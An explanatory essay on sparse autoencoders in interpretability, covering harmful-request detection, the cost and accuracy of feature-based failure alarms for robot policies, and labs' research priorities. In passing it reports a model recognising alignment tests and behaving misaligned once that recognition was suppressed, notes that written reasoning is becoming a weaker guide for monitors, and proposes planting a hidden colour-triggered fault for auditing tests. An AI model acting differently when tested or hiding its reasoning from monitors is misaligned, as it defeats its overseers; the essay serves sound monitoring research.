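*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference explains why the evidence on SAEs looks contradictory. SAEs tend to lose to simpler methods when the researcher names the concept in advance, and do well when the task is to find the concept. For known concepts, the paper cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained classifiers for 113 text tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, even with little data or unreliable labels. This makes sense because a reconstruction can't hold more information about a token than the original activation. For unknown concepts, SAEs have helped researchers find what makes people click on headlines and what a language model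 represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

Both situations arose in a single project at Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

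The features were useful for finding a flaw in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, for example in whether a prompt ended in a bracket, so a classifier could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the probes too. They think they could have found the flaw without SAEs, given more time.

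### Reading features from a live camera

Once a dictionary exists, reading its features takes very little computation. Suppose a camera supplies 30 frames a second and the model divides each frame into 256 patches. That makes 7,680 vectors a second, and with 64 active features on each, a monitor receives about 490,000 feature values a second. To produce them, the encoder multiplies each vector by a table of 768 × 6,144 weights, the size that Dokme and Vishwanath used for DINOv2. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the total is

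7,680 × 768 × 6,144 × 2 ≈ 72 billion operations a second

An A100 GPU can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so this would use about 0.02 per cent of its peak speed. Real programs run well below that peak, but even 36 such layers at once would need less than 1 per cent of it.

The table compares the camera with an agent that writes 50 tokens a second, assuming 64 features are active on each token as well.

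| Stream | Vectors per second | Feature values per second | Encoder operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, 6,144 features | 7,680 | 490,000 | 72 billion |
| Text, same size of dictionary | 50 | 3,200 | 0.5 billion |
| Text, Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 131,072 features | 50 | 3,200 | 30 billion |

The camera produces about 150 times as many feature values as the text agent. With a typical text dictionary, though, the amount of computation differs by a factor of only about 2.4. A robot policy also may not process every frame. Pi-0.5 produced only about 600 vectors a second on Jin and colleagues' real robot arm, counting one layer of each stream.

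Putting all those values into words would be very expensive. With five-token labels, a language model that read the label of every active feature would process about 2.5 million tokens a second, which costs about $27,000 an hour at the Gemini 4 Neon prices used earlier. The same model could process all 30 frames a second for about $23 an hour, at 70 tokens per frame. A practical monitor therefore has to work on the values themselves and use labels only when something looks wrong.

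Labels and tests also apply to only one dictionary of one model, so much of the work has to be redone when the model changes. Mai and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each stream they studied in each of seven robot policies. Ahmed and colleagues, whose method MIND names features from recorded facts, used two fine-tuned versions of pi-0.5 on their physical robot, one for each task, and fitted new dictionaries for each. They also had to change their procedure by subtracting an offset common to all the vectors. On the robot, this offset made up 88 to 95 per cent of the vectors' length, and no setting gave a suitably sparse dictionary until they removed it.

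Ahmed and colleagues used six dictionaries, with 36,864 features in total, for pi-0.5 in simulation. At the prices used earlier, labelling every feature from five default images would cost about $680, detection tests about $13,800, and fifty simulated rollouts per feature about $88,000. A large developer could afford that for each new model, although the six dictionaries cover only three layers. The same rollouts on a real arm, with a person resetting the scene, would take about 23,000 hours.

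Some of the one-time work can be reused between related models. Smith and colleagues found that training an existing dictionary a little further on chat data worked about as well as training a new one. The old labels would still need checking, because further training can change what a feature responds to.

### Alarms for failing robots

Ahmed and colleagues built an alarm from their named features. For each feature, it records whether the feature is active now, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it has switched on or off. A classifier trained on earlier successes and failures turns these numbers into a score. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

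An alarm built from the raw activations serves as the comparison. The table gives the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Policy and tasks | Named features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three simulated suites | 0.89–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
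| pi-0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| pi-0.5, real robot, stove task | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| pi-0.5, real robot, cup task | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two alarms are about equally good. On pi-0.5 in simulation, the named features gave false alarms on 3 per cent of the 88 successful attempts, compared with 6 per cent for the other alarm, a difference of about three false alarms against five. They also caught 99 per cent of the 77 failures, compared with 95 per cent, and typically caught them 10 steps after the attempt went wrong instead of 25. The earlier warning is probably the more useful advantage.

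On the real robot, neither alarm in the table was reliably better than guessing. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contain little of the failure. The best variant that the researchers had fixed in advance did better on the stove task, where it caught 8 of 11 failures and gave a false alarm in one of eight successful attempts.

A warning of failure is of limited use if it comes too late for the robot to recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested whether a warning can come early enough. They ran OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, where it succeeded 52 per cent of the time. They then restored saved moments from the failed attempts, let OpenVLA continue from each one, and counted how often it recovered. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which its estimated chance of success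 never rises above 10 per cent.

Over whole attempts, SAE features and raw activations were again almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. Before the point of no return, the features scored 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, but with only 95 test attempts the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Some of the predictive power may come from recognising the task, since the policy succeeded 80 per cent of the time at putting a book in a caddy and 12 per cent at putting two moka pots on a stove.

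The threshold can be set to avoid false alarms or to catch more failures:

| Alarm threshold | Successes that raise an alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

If a robot makes 1,000 attempts a day and fails 50 of them, an operator would get about 133 false alarms and 16 or 17 useful warnings at the strictest threshold. At the loosest, the operator would get about 608 false alarms and 44 useful warnings, and a factory would probably switch off the alarm at either threshold.

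Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used features to change the policy instead of watching it. State hallucination is their term for acting as if something had happened when it hasn't. A robot might close its gripper on empty air, carry nothing to the basket, and open the gripper there. They sorted attempts into successes, failures with hallucination and other failures, and gave each feature the score

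h = a_hall − ½ × (a_success + a_other)

where each a is the feature's average peak activity in one group. A feature that averages 0.8 in hallucinated failures, 0.1 in successes and 0.3 in other failures gets a score of 0.6. In the full method, they calculated activity separately for regions of the image, such as the gripper, and added further terms to the ranking.

They then retrained the policy to weaken the features most associated with hallucination and strengthen those associated with success. Across OpenVLA and pi-0.5, in simulation and on a real arm, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 21.7 percentage points and task success rose by 22.1. The policies kept 89 per cent of the behaviours that had worked before.

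Nobody had to describe a feature in words for this, but researchers had to sort the attempts by outcome and, for the real arm, mark the regions of the camera images by hand. The retraining also makes these features less useful for monitoring. Once training has suppressed them, their inactivity is weak evidence that the hallucination has stopped, so an overseer has to check the robot's behaviour.

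### What labels add to an alarm

Alarms work about as well without labels, so the benefit of labels has to come after the alarm sounds. An operator who knows that a robot is failing may still not know what to fix. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the cause may be a wrong estimate of the bowl's position or a close command issued too early. Ahmed and colleagues propose to tell these apart by checking which named features were active. If "gripper closing next" was on while "gripper near bowl" was off, they attribute the failure to an early close command.

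The linear version of their alarm makes it easy to trace a score back to such names:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ × (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here s is the score, zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, wⱼ is its weight, and the bars mark the averages over successful attempts. Suppose "bowl grasped" is active on 60 per cent of recent frames in an average success and has a weight of −5. If it hasn't been active on any recent frame, it adds −5 × (0 − 0.6) = 3 to the score. The 0.991 result on pi-0.5 comes from a version that uses decision trees, to which this exact split doesn't apply.

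In one OpenVLA failure, the decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 per cent of the evidence. Another 32 per cent came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which would tell an operator very little. A language model turned records like this one into short explanations, and 85 to 89 per cent of its answers about the grasp, the placing and the motion matched the record. But it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule applied to the same records was right in 16. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages of a task well enough to separate the types of failure.

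Researchers can also get names more simply, by training a linear probe for each concept on MIND's recorded facts. On the real robot, probes could read every concept from the raw activations, with median scores above 0.99 in the backbone. The dictionary's features, read from the same token, kept names for only 14 concepts on the stove task and 6 on the cup task. An overseer who wants to know whether the policy represents the lid as grasped would do better with a probe.

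A dictionary could do more than a set of probes if some of its features represent things not on MIND's preset list, but MIND leaves those features unnamed. The 4,425 named features in its pi-0.5 monitor cover 31 concepts, an average of more than 140 features per concept, and the other 88 per cent of the features have no name.

Rogers and colleagues tried to describe features without a list. They picked features that were strongly active in failures or successes, extracted clips of the moments when each became active, and had a vision-language model describe them. For example, one feature was most active in 30 attempts, 29 of which failed. The robot was usually almost still beside the object it should have picked up. Across 12 feature-task pairs, the descriptions scored 0.76 on new clips, while descriptions shuffled between features scored 0.58. One description, of an open gripper approaching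 a pot, scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

This approach needs far fewer labels than describing the whole dictionary. After a failure, an overseer could take the 100 unnamed features whose activity changed most, label them from images for about $2, and run detection tests for another $38. Yan and colleagues took a similar shortcut with their Diplomacy agent. The labels would come too late to stop the robot, but they could help an investigator work out what happened. But the method depends on somebody noticing the failure. If a policy repeatedly behaves badly without failing a task or setting off an alarm, the overseer would not know which features to label, and would still need labels for much of the dictionary to find the problem.

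### What the laboratories decided

After the harmful-request experiment and similar results elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs had some use but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and they suspected the field had invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to help with mysterious failures.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by the Google DeepMind team in late 2025, recommends a broader change of direction, in which researchers start with simple methods and judge progress by performance on useful tasks instead of reconstruction error. In its main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with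 this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

The researchers in this example knew what they were looking for, which fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw. Google DeepMind likewise calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" and says researchers used them to discover that language models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. It also warns that most interpretability methods work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on agents in complex environments.

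Anthropic has been more hopeful. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The article argues that the field has failed to explain how AI systems behave. Anthropic's trial of features on Claude Opus 4.6 came ten months after Amodei's essay.

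Developers have another reason to want a way to read activations. Many monitors now rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable, and mentions actions and activations as other things to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, also reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. A policy such as OpenVLA outputs movements with no written reasoning, so its overseers have never been able to monitor it this way.

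### Optimists and sceptics

Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that everything a network computes is open to inspection, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in that view. Price is also less of an obstacle than it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could label a million features from images for about a tenth of the price of using Gemini 4 Neon, and a simulator can name robot features without an explainer. Alarms built from named features are about as accurate as those built from raw activations, so an overseer can have the names without losing much accuracy.

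Better explainers should help too. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga expects automatic labels to improve because their main weakness is that AI models describe features too loosely. That is plausible for distinct sounds and for objects in pictures, where newer methods already produce better labels, but less plausible for features that no explainer could describe simply.

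Sceptics doubt that the labels mean as much as their scores suggest. agarriga cites a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues in which automatic labelling seemed to work just as well on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A test that such a model can pass is little help in judging what a trained model has learned. MIND's naming rule is less prone to this problem. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted a dictionary to an untrained copy of OpenVLA, 84 per cent of its features were never active, and none of the rest got a name that held up on new attempts.

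That addresses the concern for named features, but not for the much larger number without names. The dictionaries also miss part of what the policy computes. MIND's dictionaries for one layer of pi-0.5 left about a quarter of the variance unexplained on new arrangements of objects, and those for the action expert left 31 to 43 per cent unexplained on the real robot. No explainer can label what the dictionaries miss, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that this error is going away.

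Sceptics also have the stronger case on known problems. Linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did, a simple steering direction was at least as good as SAEs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and raw activations predict robot failures about as well as features do. This could change, since Peng and colleagues mention some newer results in which SAEs compete with simpler methods on known concepts, especially when cost matters. For now, an overseer looking for a specific failure has little reason to label a dictionary of features first.

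The remaining disagreement is about unknown problems, and lower prices won't settle it. In language models, researchers can test it directly by training a hidden goal into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. SAEs have helped in such exercises. For a robot, researchers could train a policy to grip fragile objects too hard whenever a certain colour is in view. One team would search for the behaviour with labelled features, another with raw activations, and a third with only the recordings. If the first team found such behaviours more often or sooner, that would be good evidence that labelling a robot's features is worth the cost. Nobody seems to have run this test yet.
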